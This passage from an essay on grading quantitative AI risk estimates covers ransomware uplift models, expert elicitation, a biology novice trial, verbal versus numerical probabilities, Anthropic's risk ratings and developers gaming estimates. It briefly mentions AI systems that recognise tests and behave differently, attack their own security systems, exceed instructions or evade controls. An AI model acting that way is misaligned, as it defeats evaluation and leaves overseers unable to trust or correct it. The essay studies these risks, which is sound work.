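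SaferAI has not yet validated the models against real incidents, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as "validated through extensive application" to cyberattacks, but applying it shows only that people can carry out the six steps, not that the resulting estimates match observations that weren't used to produce them.

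Murray and colleagues made one rough comparison of this kind, for the baseline. Their figures imply that the ten groups together collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. The groups have about 100 members, out of perhaps 3,000 people in the business. If everyone earned about the same, all ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

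That is reassuringly close, and a baseline that was wrong by a factor of 100 would probably have failed the test. But the totals can match even if the inputs are wrong, since half the success rate and twice as many attempts would give the same result. Ransoms also make up only a fifth of the damage in the model, and the comparison doesn't test the recovery costs. Most importantly, it concerns a world without AI, so it provides no evidence about uplift.

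Some errors were visible without outside data. An AI system that can complete a harder task is assumed to be able to complete the easier ones too, so its estimated risk should never be lower than that of a less capable system. The simulated experts sometimes gave it a lower estimate. They also estimated that late-2025 AI would reduce the damage from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these reductions partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in the procedure. The simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the extreme values and lowered the average. One of the human experts gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline.

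A reviewer who finds such errors can lower an estimate's grade immediately. Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them, because a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary one input at a time to see how much the result changes. This shows which inputs matter most and where an error may be harmless, but it can't reveal an input that nobody included.

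### Whether to break the question into steps

SaferAI could have simply shown cybersecurity experts a new AI model, described everything it could do, and asked how much damage the model would cause in a year. The argument for this approach is that a chain of steps, however easy to follow, may leave out what matters most.

In the earlier hospital example, AI raised the yearly loss from $10 million to $22.5 million. But criminals would notice that the attacks had become more profitable. If enough new gangs joined in to double the number of attempts, the loss would be $45 million. Hospitals would react as well. If they improved their defenses enough to halve the success rate, and no new gangs appeared, the loss would be $11.25 million, only slightly more than before AI. The total could therefore be badly wrong even if the estimates for the original steps were all correct.

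Many such reactions are possible. Criminals may have already exploited the easiest targets, governments may step in if losses grow fast enough, and software companies can use the same AI to find and fix their own flaws. Experts who answer the direct question can in principle account for all of this, but SaferAI's models hold defenses constant.

Agreement among experts about each step doesn't solve the problem either, because they may still disagree about the total. If so, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and an analyst who multiplies the agreed figures hides that disagreement by using a structure the experts may never have accepted. SaferAI's own comparison shows that agreement on some of the parts can be misleading. In the small-business scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for some of the quantities,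 such as the number of attackers, were much lower, and the two groups' totals were far apart.

SaferAI has several reasons to ask experts about the steps of an attack rather than about total yearly damage. The experts it worked with found narrow questions easier to reason about. Even so, they often interpreted the same question differently, and a question about the total would leave much more room for this. One expert might picture an attack on a small clinic and another an attack on a national hospital chain, so they would appear to disagree about the risk when they were answering different questions. Some older studies of expert judgment, though not about AI, also found that breaking a question into parts improved the answers. And a company could not tell from a single total which step to make harder for attackers.

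To model the reactions explicitly, SaferAI would have to ask experts how strongly profits affect the number of attacks and how quickly hospitals respond to attacks. If the experts' answers were wrong, the more realistic model could be less accurate than the simple one.

The objection succeeds against anyone who claims that the total must be about right because every step looks reasonable. It does not show that direct estimates are more accurate. Experts who estimate the total directly might also forget that profits attract criminals, and nobody could tell, because they would not have written down a model. SaferAI still has a strong case that breaking an estimate into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree and what to fix.

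Nobody has compared the accuracy of the two methods for AI-enabled attacks, though it would not be hard. Two panels could forecast next year's reported losses from a dozen kinds of cybercrime, one panel directly and the other step by step. Until somebody tries this, a graded standard should not reserve its higher grades for estimates built from steps. It could reasonably require steps to help reviewers, but there is no evidence yet that they make the totals for these attacks more accurate.

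### Testing one step with an experiment

Risk models of biological weapons usually include a step in which someone without training tries to do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this step in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or ordinary internet sources only, on tasks like those needed to produce a virus from its genetic code. The few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants.

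About four of the novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five of those without it (6.6%), so the difference could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues also combined the results for individual tasks and estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

If an analyst's risk model assumed that mid-2025 AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, the analyst should use this result to lower that figure. But the analyst can't tell from the trial whether AI had no effect or doubled the success rate, because both possibilities lie within the interval. Small effects are hard to detect when so few people succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong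 and colleagues had.

The remaining uncertainty grows if a risk model applies the same figure to several tasks in a row. With three tasks, an uplift of 1.4 at each would make success at all three 2.7 times as likely. Using the ends of the interval instead, AI would multiply the chance of success by anywhere from 0.4 to 18. Few analysts would accept the factor of 18, given that the participants with AI were no more likely to finish the sequence. This is a good reason to test whole sequences as well as single tasks when researchers have the resources.

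The trial is most useful for checking whether benchmark scores predict real-world effects. The best AI models already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Someone who knew only those scores might have expected the models to help novices a great deal. SaferAI's experts had to make a similar inference from Cybench and BountyBench to real attacks, so the result is a reason for caution about their estimates. Hacking may differ from laboratory work, though, because an AI can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, while a person still has to handle the cells in a laboratory.

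The trial also has limits that a bigger sample would not remove. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, AI developers had moved on to newer models. People who volunteer for a study may be less persistent or more careful than someone planning an attack. The trial also provides no evidence about how many people want to make a biological weapon, whether they could obtain the materials, or how many people they would harm. A risk model needs figures for all of these.

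Even so, this kind of evidence should earn a high grade for rigor. Hong and colleagues registered their design in advance and fixed their statistical methods before they knew which participants had used AI, and independent judges assessed the results. People who had expected a large uplift, or none, therefore could not easily explain away a result that disappointed them.

### Scoring forecasts that have come due

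A risk model also depends on an estimate of when AI will gain a dangerous ability, and forecasts of AI progress can be checked much sooner than forecasts of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the experts came closer.

How much weight the experts deserve as a result depends on how many separate tests they passed. If the tournament's four measures of AI progress were independent, and the experts had given each outcome a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7% (the averages given earlier), the results would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 41 to 1. But all four measures depended on how quickly AI was improving overall, so they may amount to little more than one test, which would favor the experts by about 2.5 to 1.

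These results can correct only part of a risk estimate. Suppose an analyst predicts that a certain kind of cyberattack will cost $100 million a year until AI can find serious software flaws unaided, and $200 million a year afterward. If AI gains that ability three years earlier than expected, the analyst should move the predicted increase to the earlier date. That correction is useful because a developer may need safeguards sooner. But the early arrival is no evidence about whether the increase will be $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion.

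Analysts could make that figure easier to test by turning their models into short-term forecasts of harm. SaferAI's estimates for an AI that completes both benchmarks described a system that was hypothetical in 2025. Once criminals can use such a system, the estimates become predictions about actual years. To make them testable, SaferAI would have to say which published loss figures it expected to change, by how much and by when. It would also need narrower ranges, or enough different predictions to reveal a pattern of errors. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records would still apply to catastrophes, but a developer whose forecasts of ordinary losses were always too low would find it harder to defend its forecasts of catastrophic losses.

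### Giving several teams the same problem

Before outcomes are known, researchers can check whether separate teams get the same answer. In the European ASSURANCE project, around 2000, seven teams independently analyzed the risks of one ammonia storage plant. They estimated very different frequencies for the same accidents, but the teams that used probabilistic methods largely agreed on how to rank the accidents. The coordinators then broke down the analyses to find out which assumptions, data and methods had caused the differences.

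The disagreement shows that at least some of the frequencies were badly wrong, even though nobody knew the true ones. If two teams put the chance of the same leak at one in 100 and one in 100,000 a year, at least one of them is off by a factor of more than 30. The analyses might still help an owner decide which leak to prevent first, but a regulator could not use them to decide whether the plant met a numerical limit, because the answer would depend on which team the owner had hired.

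Nobody has yet organized an equivalent exercise for AI, but it would be affordable. If each team spent what SaferAI spent on expert elicitation for one scenario, five teams would spend about $50,000 in total, plus the cost of building the models. Jackson and colleagues already want the field to maintain several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and to use disagreements between them to help identify which assumptions matter. They warn that models with different structures are hard to compare. An organizer could reduce this problem by specifying the attacker, the target, the period and the unit of harm, and leaving everything else to the teams.

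Agreement would be harder to interpret than disagreement, since teams that use the same data and consult the same experts can share the same mistakes. SaferAI's simulated experts are an extreme case. They agreed with one another more closely than the human experts did, but all five were Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different instructions. SaferAI also used that model's Cybench score to define the current state of the art. Jackson and colleagues worry about this kind of circularity, in which AI systems help estimate the danger from systems like themselves. Five human teams that all relied on one survey of ransomware victims would also risk sharing mistakes, though less severely. A standard should therefore require checking how much the teams had in common before giving any credit for their agreement.

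### Which checks are available for which risks

Estimates of cyberattack risk can be checked in more ways than estimates of the other main risks. Researchers can run experiments on single steps of an attack, and for ordinary crime they can compare forecasts with losses every year. Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper that if a model predicted ten times as much damage and yearly losses did not visibly rise, analysts would know to review the model. Smaller errors could easily go unnoticed. The security company Sophos reported that the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and fell by half in another, so a doubling caused by AI could be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Surveys and incident reports for 2024 and early 2025 also disagree about the average ransom, putting it anywhere from about $550,000 to $2.73 million, partly because they cover different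 victims.

Analysts also need to know how often nothing went wrong. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) sets out the data needed to test a related idea, that AI systems cause more harm when they are more automated. To have a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference, researchers would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them involving systems with little automation. They would also need to know how many systems of each kind were in use, since 50 failures among 100 systems is a much higher failure rate than 50 among a million. The equivalent for cybercrime is the number of failed attacks, but attackers seldom publicize these and victims may never notice them.

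Some of these checks are unavailable for state espionage. Researchers cannot recruit a government's best hackers for a randomized trial, and successful spying may leave no loss to record. A good track record of estimating ransomware risk would be weak evidence that estimates of espionage risk are accurate.

Researchers can run good experiments on some steps of a biological attack, but they have very few outcomes to compare their estimates with. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is not very low. By the formula from the aircraft software example, 20 years without an attack would imply with 95% confidence that the average was below about 0.15 a year, or one attack every seven years. If only the last three years count, because AI was not much help before then, the limit rises to about one attack a year, which would contradict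 only the highest estimates. Teams can still compare their models, and researchers can repeat trials like Hong and colleagues' with newer AI, but nobody can ethically test the later steps on real people.

Estimates of loss-of-control risk have the least evidence to check them against. Jackson and colleagues find no historical analogues for mapping these scenarios, and no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK to give different teams a shared list of steps. Experiments can measure some of the behavior involved, as when OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack the security systems around it. But an AI system, unlike a cell culture, may recognize a test and behave differently. A low rate of harmful behavior in testing could therefore mean that the system is safe or that it recognized the test. Better records of smaller incidents outside tests, in which AI systems exceeded their instructions or evaded controls,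 would help to distinguish the two.

A standard could account for these differences by capping the grade for each type of risk. An estimate of ordinary ransomware losses might eventually earn a top grade if its predictions proved accurate. An estimate of biological weapons risk could earn high grades for individual laboratory steps but not for the total risk. For now, an estimate of the probability of losing control of an AI should probably stay in the lowest grade, however carefully it was made. The caps could rise as researchers developed new tests. To keep readers from mistaking the best available evidence for good evidence, a developer would have to report the caps along with the estimate.

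## Whether numbers mislead more than the words they replace

A cap printed beside an estimate helps only readers who notice it and know what it means, and critics of quantification doubt that many will. They fear that a graded standard would produce many estimates stated more precisely than the evidence supports. But a developer who avoids numbers usually writes something like "very low" instead, which readers can also misunderstand.

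### How an estimate comes to look more exact than it is

Much false precision probably comes from people copying an estimate without its range. Suppose analysts estimate that an AI system would add $100 million a year to ransomware losses, and are 90% sure the true figure is between $10 million and $1 billion. The company's summary gives the $100 million and leaves the range in an appendix. A newspaper quotes the summary, and a minister quotes the newspaper. By then the figure looks exact, although nobody has said anything false. Reviewers made a similar complaint about the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study. The 2022 forecasting tournament's 3% chance of extinction is also much easier to remember than the range of 0.25% to 12% that covered the middle half of the experts' estimates.

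Readers may also mistake detail for evidence. A diagram with nine stages and a probability at each looks better researched than one expert's hunch, even if all nine probabilities are that expert's hunches. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to a cognitive bias. People are used to probabilities derived by a sound method, so they trust a numerical estimate more than a verbal one, even when the number is a guess.

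A graded standard adds its own risk, because officials may take a high grade as a sign that the number is right. A standards committee could cheaply measure how common this mistake is during a trial. It could show some officials an estimate with its grade and others the same estimate without one, then ask both groups how far wrong the estimate might be.

### Four uncertain factors multiplied together

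Analysts can also mislead themselves when they combine several ranges. Suppose the $100 million is the product of SaferAI's four factors, from the number of attackers to the damage per attack. Each factor follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and the top of its 90% range is ten times the bottom. How wide is the range for the total?

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a range that spans a factor of 10 is 1 unit wide. If the four factors are independent, a high value for one will often meet a low value for another, and the widths combine like the sides of a right triangle. If the factors all move together, nothing offsets anything and the widths simply add up:

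independent: √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 units, so the range spans a factor of 10² = 100

moving together: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 units, so the range spans a factor of 10⁴ = 10,000

The yearly loss is between $10 million and $1 billion in the first case, and between $1 million and $10 billion in the second. Partial dependence, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of logarithms, widens the range from a factor of 100 in the first case to a factor of about 1,450.

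The median loss stays at $100 million, but the average of a lognormal distribution rises as the range widens, because very large losses become more likely. The average yearly loss is about $270 million if the factors are independent and about $5 billion if they move together. A regulator that limits the average yearly loss to $1 billion would therefore approve the system in the first case and reject it in the second, even though the analysts gave the same range for every factor.

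The factors probably depend on each other to some extent. If hospitals' defenses are worse than the analysts think, more attacks will succeed and each will do more damage. The analysts' mistakes can also be linked. If the analysts rely on a test that overstates the AI's hacking skill, they will overestimate several factors at once.

Most current AI risk models nevertheless treat their parameters as independent. SaferAI's simulation may capture a little of the dependence by using the same expert's estimates for every factor in a given run, since someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the next. Jackson and colleagues report that some models based on FAIR, the most mature method for quantifying cyber risk, also assume independence or only weak correlation. A Bayesian network can represent the dependencies between parameters, but it requires more estimates from experts,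 who already struggle to give well-calibrated ones.

Assuming independence also lets an analyst report a narrower range without learning anything. Someone whose estimate of a total spans a 10,000-fold range can split the total into four factors, give each a tenfold range, multiply them as if they were independent, and report a 100-fold range. A reviewer should ask for the calculation with and without that assumption.

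### Confidence scores that failed simple tests

Safety engineers have already tried to quantify something close to a rigor grade. In some industries, a company has to present a safety case, an argument backed by tests and analyses that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed formulas that turn an assessor's trust in each piece of evidence into a score for the whole argument. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined 12 of these techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017). They looked for cases in which each technique gave an implausible answer and found them for nine. The papers proposing the other three had no suitable example to work from.

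In one test by Graydon and Holloway, a system has 21 hazards, and the assessor has reasonable evidence that the engineers have dealt with all of them. The technique scores the evidence for the system's safety at 0.80 out of 1. Then the evidence about one hazard collapses, and the assessor cuts the score for that evidence from 0.80 to 0.05. The good evidence about the other hazards outweighs the bad, so the overall score falls only to 0.77, which still counts as acceptable. Graydon and Holloway then relabel 19 of the hazards as a single hazard without changing the system or the evidence. The score drops to 0.08, so whether the system passes depends on how its engineers grouped the hazards.

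Another technique combined evidence that engineers had eliminated two hazards with confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list from 85% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell from 89% to 86%. Yet someone who is nearly certain that the list is incomplete has little reason to be 86% sure that the system is safe. A formula like this would be particularly bad for general-purpose AI, whose failures nobody can list in advance.

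A third technique recorded how often failures happen separately from how bad they are. In one hypothetical system, a failure that causes a loss of 1 billion units happens one time in a billion, and a failure that causes a loss of 10 units happens one time in 1,000. In another, the losses are swapped, so the billion-unit loss happens one time in 1,000. The second system's expected loss is about a million times greater, but the technique produced the same list of frequencies and the same list of losses for both.

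The example closest to a graded standard is a questionnaire about a hazard log, which is engineers' record of the dangers they have identified. Assessors answer questions such as whether an independent person checked the log and whether there is information on the competence of the people involved. Graydon and Holloway imagined one hopelessly incompetent engineer compiling the log and another checking it, with records of their incompetence on file. The log could still score very high, because assessors are asked only whether the records exist, not what they contain.

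Supporters had little evidence that the 12 techniques worked. Only two had been tested empirically. In one test, researchers used the judgments of 31 master's students both to set the formula's parameters and to check its accuracy. In the other, researchers asked 21 safety experts whether the technique would make assessments more accurate, and 13 agreed while eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway argue that a number no more reliable than a verbal judgment may be riskier, because some readers will trust it more.

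Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that most of these failures come from applying arithmetic to unsound arguments. In their method, assessors check the logic first and calculate confidence only if the argument is sound. The collapsed evidence about one hazard would stop the assessment before averaging could hide it. They also multiply confidence in the list of hazards by confidence in the rest of the argument, so 90% and 85% give 76.5%, and almost no confidence in the list brings the result close to zero.

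This probably avoids the worst absurdities, but it doesn't show that 76.5% is accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the figure appropriate, although they don't compare such figures with how systems later performed. They recommend the calculation only as a supplement to other review.

All of this work concerns confidence in safety arguments, not the probability of harm, so applying it to AI risk estimates is an inference. The practical lesson still carries over fairly well. A committee that wanted to combine grades by formula should first test the formula on extreme cases, as Graydon and Holloway recommend for any new technique, and a broken step should fail on its own no matter how good the other steps are.

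### What readers make of verbal probabilities

Bloomfield and Rushby also give a historical example of words misleading people and one of numbers doing so. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. In the case of the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986, engineers had worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

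Psychologists have studied the vague phrases more systematically, using reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. The answers differed significantly from the official definitions, even among readers who had the definitions in front of them. People's existing views on climate change also affected how they interpreted the phrases.

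Budescu and other colleagues repeated the exercise in 24 countries in 2014. Readers tended to interpret the phrases as closer to 50% than intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less likely and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning. That fix is easy, but it works by adding the numbers that verbal ratings leave out.

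Organizations also define the same words differently. "Very unlikely" means less than 10% in an IPCC report and between 5% and 20% in the guidance for US intelligence analysts. "Low" is even vaguer. According to MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, refineries routinely accept a yearly risk from a single source of up to very roughly a one in 10,000 chance of one death. NASA accepts a one in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. A refinery engineer and a NASA engineer might both call the risk they accept "low" and mean probabilities that differ by a factor of about 37.

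### What risk matrices get wrong

Many organizations use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity with a rating in each cell. Engineers with hundreds of risks to sort often round each probability to the nearest factor of ten, as MIRI describes, and place the risk on the grid. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) shows mathematically that the resulting order can be the reverse of the true one.

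Take a matrix with two rows and two columns. Probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the dividing line for each is 0.5. A risk is "low" if both values are below the line, "medium" if one is above it, and "high" if both are. Now compare two risks:

probability 0.6 × severity 0.15 = 0.09, rated "medium"

probability 0.4 × severity 0.35 = 0.14, rated "low"

The "low" risk is the bigger of the two. If the probability and severity of every risk on the list add up to 0.75, as they do for these two, every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one. A manager would then do better deciding what to fix first by tossing a coin than by following the matrix.

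Cox's reversal depends on frequent harms being milder than rare ones. This pattern is fairly natural for AI misuse, since ordinary fraud is common and a mass-casualty attack would be extremely rare. A developer that switched from numbers to a colored grid could therefore prioritize the wrong risks, and readers who saw only the colors could not detect the mistake. Banded estimates share some of this weakness, but an assessor who keeps the underlying figures can check the order of the risks.

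Coarse categories do little damage when the gap between a risk and the limit is very large. MIRI's risk assessor compares the median estimate in a 2023 survey of AI experts, a 5–10% chance of human extinction from AI, with a limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton during the Manhattan Project. Compton decided to leave if the chance of the bomb igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. Even if the survey figure were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still exceed his limit. The essay acknowledges a mismatch that more precise numbers would not fix, which is that the survey figure covers an entire field, while a risk assessment usually covers one project for a year.

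### What rounding a forecast costs

The best evidence that exact probabilities can be worth having comes from Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament into coarser categories, including the seven that US intelligence analysts use, and scored the original and rounded forecasts against what had happened. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The result did not depend on the most extreme probabilities, on questions about the near future or on a particular scoring rule.

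Suppose a forecaster correctly gives an event a 78% chance. Intelligence analysts would call it "likely", which covers 55% to 80%, and a reader might take that to mean the midpoint, 67.5%. Under the Brier rule, which squares the error, the expected penalty rises from 0.172 to 0.183, or about 6%. If the true chance were 67%, the rounding would add almost nothing to the penalty. The loss of accuracy on any one forecast is usually small, but forecasters can avoid it simply by giving the number.

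This finding may apply less to AI risk estimates than to geopolitical forecasts. The tournament's questions, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date, had clear answers within a fairly short time. Forecasters could learn from their scores and draw on plenty of relevant history, so their exact numbers contained information that rounding removed. An expert who can't distinguish a 1% chance of losing control of an AI from a 3% chance loses no information by calling both "very unlikely". The study therefore supports exact estimates for things like next year's ransomware losses, where forecasters can build a record, much more strongly than for unprecedented catastrophes.

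However, accuracy scores can understate the harm from rounding when an event is both rare and terrible. The lowest of the seven intelligence categories covers 1% to 5%. An analyst limited to those categories would have to put a one in 10,000 chance of a million deaths in the same category as a one in 100 chance, although the expected number of deaths is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Yet rounding a true chance of one in 10,000 up to 1% adds only about 0.0001 to the expected Brier penalty. A standard that relied on words would need several more of them below "very unlikely", each with a numerical definition.

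### From "very low" to "low" at Anthropic

In the system card it publishes with each new AI model, Anthropic rates the model's alignment risk, broadly the risk of serious harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A reader might reasonably conclude that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous.

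Anthropic kept its headline risk rating at "very low" while judging that the risk had risen. It described the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low" but higher than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again rates the risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 refers to the "very low" rating of another model, Claude Fable 5, and reports no new concerning alignment properties. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the risk from Opus 5 itself was rated "very low", but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

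Anthropic then raised its company-wide rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the date as August 14, says the period covered ended on July 15, and reports that the rating in February was "very low". Opus 5 came out between July 15 and August 14. Opus 5.5 may simply have inherited the new rating, in which case a card for Opus 5 written in September might also have said "low".

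A reader can infer that Anthropic was more worried in August than in February. But the terms "very low" and "low" don't indicate how much more, or how much of the change came from the new model rather than from new evidence about all of Anthropic's models. If "very low" meant a chance below one in 1,000 and "low" meant one in 1,000 to one in 100, the change could be a rise from 0.09% to 0.11%, which hardly matters, or from 0.001% to 0.9%, which is 900 times as high.

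A bare number would have been clearer about the size of the risk but possibly more misleading. If the cards had given 0.05% and 0.2%, readers would have concluded that the risk had quadrupled. But if each figure had a range spanning a factor of 100, the first would run from 0.005% to 0.5% and the second from 0.02% to 2%. Readers could not tell from those ranges alone whether the risk had risen, so "quadrupled" would be the kind of false precision that critics worry about.

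The size of a change in risk may be easier to estimate than the level of risk. Estimates for two dates might both depend on the same guess about how often Anthropic's monitoring would miss a harmful action. If that guess is ten times too high, both estimates are ten times too high, but the ratio between them is still right. Anthropic might therefore have been able to defend a statement such as "two to six times the February level, mainly because of the cybersecurity incidents" without claiming to know either level well. Readers would have learned more from that than from "low", though they would still need to know which harms the rating covered and over what period.

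Verbal ratings still require arithmetic. In the August report, Anthropic breaks misalignment risk into several terms, some of which multiply together, and rates most of them with phrases such as "low", "very low" and "somewhat low". If "low" means 1–10% and "somewhat low" means 10–30%, their product is anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. Anyone who combines the ratings has to make assumptions like these, and readers can't check them unless they are written down.

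Outsiders can still challenge a verbal rating. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, did so in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The review examined a "very low" rating from February for a different danger, catastrophic risk from AI that automates research and development. METR saw some non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating. But when a critic disputes that a risk is "very low", readers can't tell whether the critic thinks it is twice as high or 100 times as high. MIRI's risk assessor complains that no major AI lab appears to have published a concrete estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards, and that a mature industry would at least give such an estimate to its own decision-makers.

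### Reporting rules for a standard

None of these studies compared how people decide about AI risks when they see numbers and when they see words, so the evidence is indirect. It is strong enough to reject the idea that words are the cautious choice. Readers disagree about what words mean, coarse ratings can put risks in the wrong order, and a rating can stay the same while the risk rises. The critics are right about bare numbers, however, and a standard could deal with many of their complaints through rules on reporting:

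- Every figure appears with its range, in the summary and the press release as well as the technical report. Bare point estimates do not comply.
- Each estimate specifies the harm, the period, the AI systems it covers and the baseline for comparison.
- Analysts list the factors they treated as independent, and give the result again with those factors moving together.
- A verbal rating comes with a numerical range. If the developer changes the scale or its general assessment, it rates the previous model again by the new one.
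- The report names the important harms that the estimate leaves out.

For the ransomware example, a developer might write, "We expect this system to add about $100 million a year to ransomware losses. Our 90% range is $10 million to $1 billion if the four factors are independent, and $1 million to $10 billion if they move together. The estimate excludes the cost of corrupted patient records." This wording is clumsy, but a journalist who wants to quote only the $100 million has to ignore the range in the next sentence.

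The rules can't guarantee that the range is right. Experts may be overconfident about the ends of a range as well as the middle, and no range allows for a kind of attack that nobody thought of. Analysts who follow every rule can still publish a range that is much too narrow, and following the rules will make it look more trustworthy.

When a risk has almost no evidence behind it, an honest range may be so wide that its middle value means very little. The range for the chance of losing control of an AI, for example, might run from one in a million to one in ten. Readers would quote the middle value anyway, so a standard could forbid central estimates for such risks and require only the range, with reasons for each end. Some readers would still work out a midpoint themselves.

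## Whether developers would game a graded standard

A developer that wanted a low figure could follow all of those reporting rules and still get one by choosing inputs that produced a low range. The temptation would be greatest if a lighter review or permission to release the model depended on the figure.

### Where a developer could steer an estimate

A few small choices can change an estimate a lot. Suppose a careful analysis finds that an AI system would add $22.5 million a year to the damage from attacks on hospitals, $12.5 million of it from ransomware shutdowns and $10 million from corrupted patient records. The developer then makes four choices, one after another.

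| Choice | Added damage per year |
|---|---|
| Include everything | $22.5 million |
| Leave out corrupted records because the data are poor | $12.5 million |
| Pick experts who expect 25% of attacks to get in, not 30% | $8.75 million |
| Test the AI without hacking tools, so that the experts expect 120 attacks a year, not 150 | $5 million |
| Count only what the AI adds to the harm from a competitor's model, which already adds $4 million | $1 million |

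The estimate has fallen by more than 95% without the developer making a false statement. The developer also has a plausible excuse for each choice, since the data on corrupted records may be poor and the competitor's model is on sale.

Outsiders would spot some of these choices more easily than others. A hospital administrator might notice the missing records. The choice of experts is harder to question, because any panel leaves out people who would have answered differently. In the earlier example, five experts put a probability at 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 40%. Replacing the expert who said 40% with one who says 2% cuts the average from 11.2% to 3.6%, even if the company chose its formula in advance.

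Weak testing may be the hardest way to game a graded standard to detect, because its records can look much like those of a thorough test that found nothing. Collman and colleagues point out that tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, since later users may get more out of it. A company that wants a low score can allow the model fewer attempts or give it worse tools.

The developer could also grade itself generously. Under the grades sketched earlier, a Grade 2 estimate needs ten experts, half of them outsiders. The developer might count consultants as outsiders even if it provides most of their income.

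### Measuring risk against a competitor's model

Any estimate of uplift needs a baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider it generally sensible to measure added risk, but they object to using competitors' models as the baseline. They found that thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

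OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the other developer. Clauses like this govern when a company may weaken its safeguards, so applying them to risk estimates is an inference. But a developer choosing a baseline for a risk estimate would have the same reason to choose a dangerous competitor as that baseline.

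The comparison is difficult even for a company acting in good faith. It has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, and both are hard to judge from outside. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether even its own model needed them. The company must also show that weakening its safeguards would add little to the total risk, which Williams and colleagues doubt will often be true. Criminals may not know about the competitor's model, or may get more from using two models together than from either alone. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the number of users.

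The total risk can grow large even if every company accurately compares its new model with those already on sale. Suppose a rule lets each new model add at most $5 million a year to the losses from existing models. Ten companies could each add $4 million, one after another, for a total of $40 million a year, without breaking the rule. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster one, a "race to the bottom", in which one company drops its safeguards and the rest follow to avoid losing business.

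The choice of baseline can greatly affect whether a model counts as critical. Meta's framework treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models could each fall outside the category because the other existed, although Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the definition.

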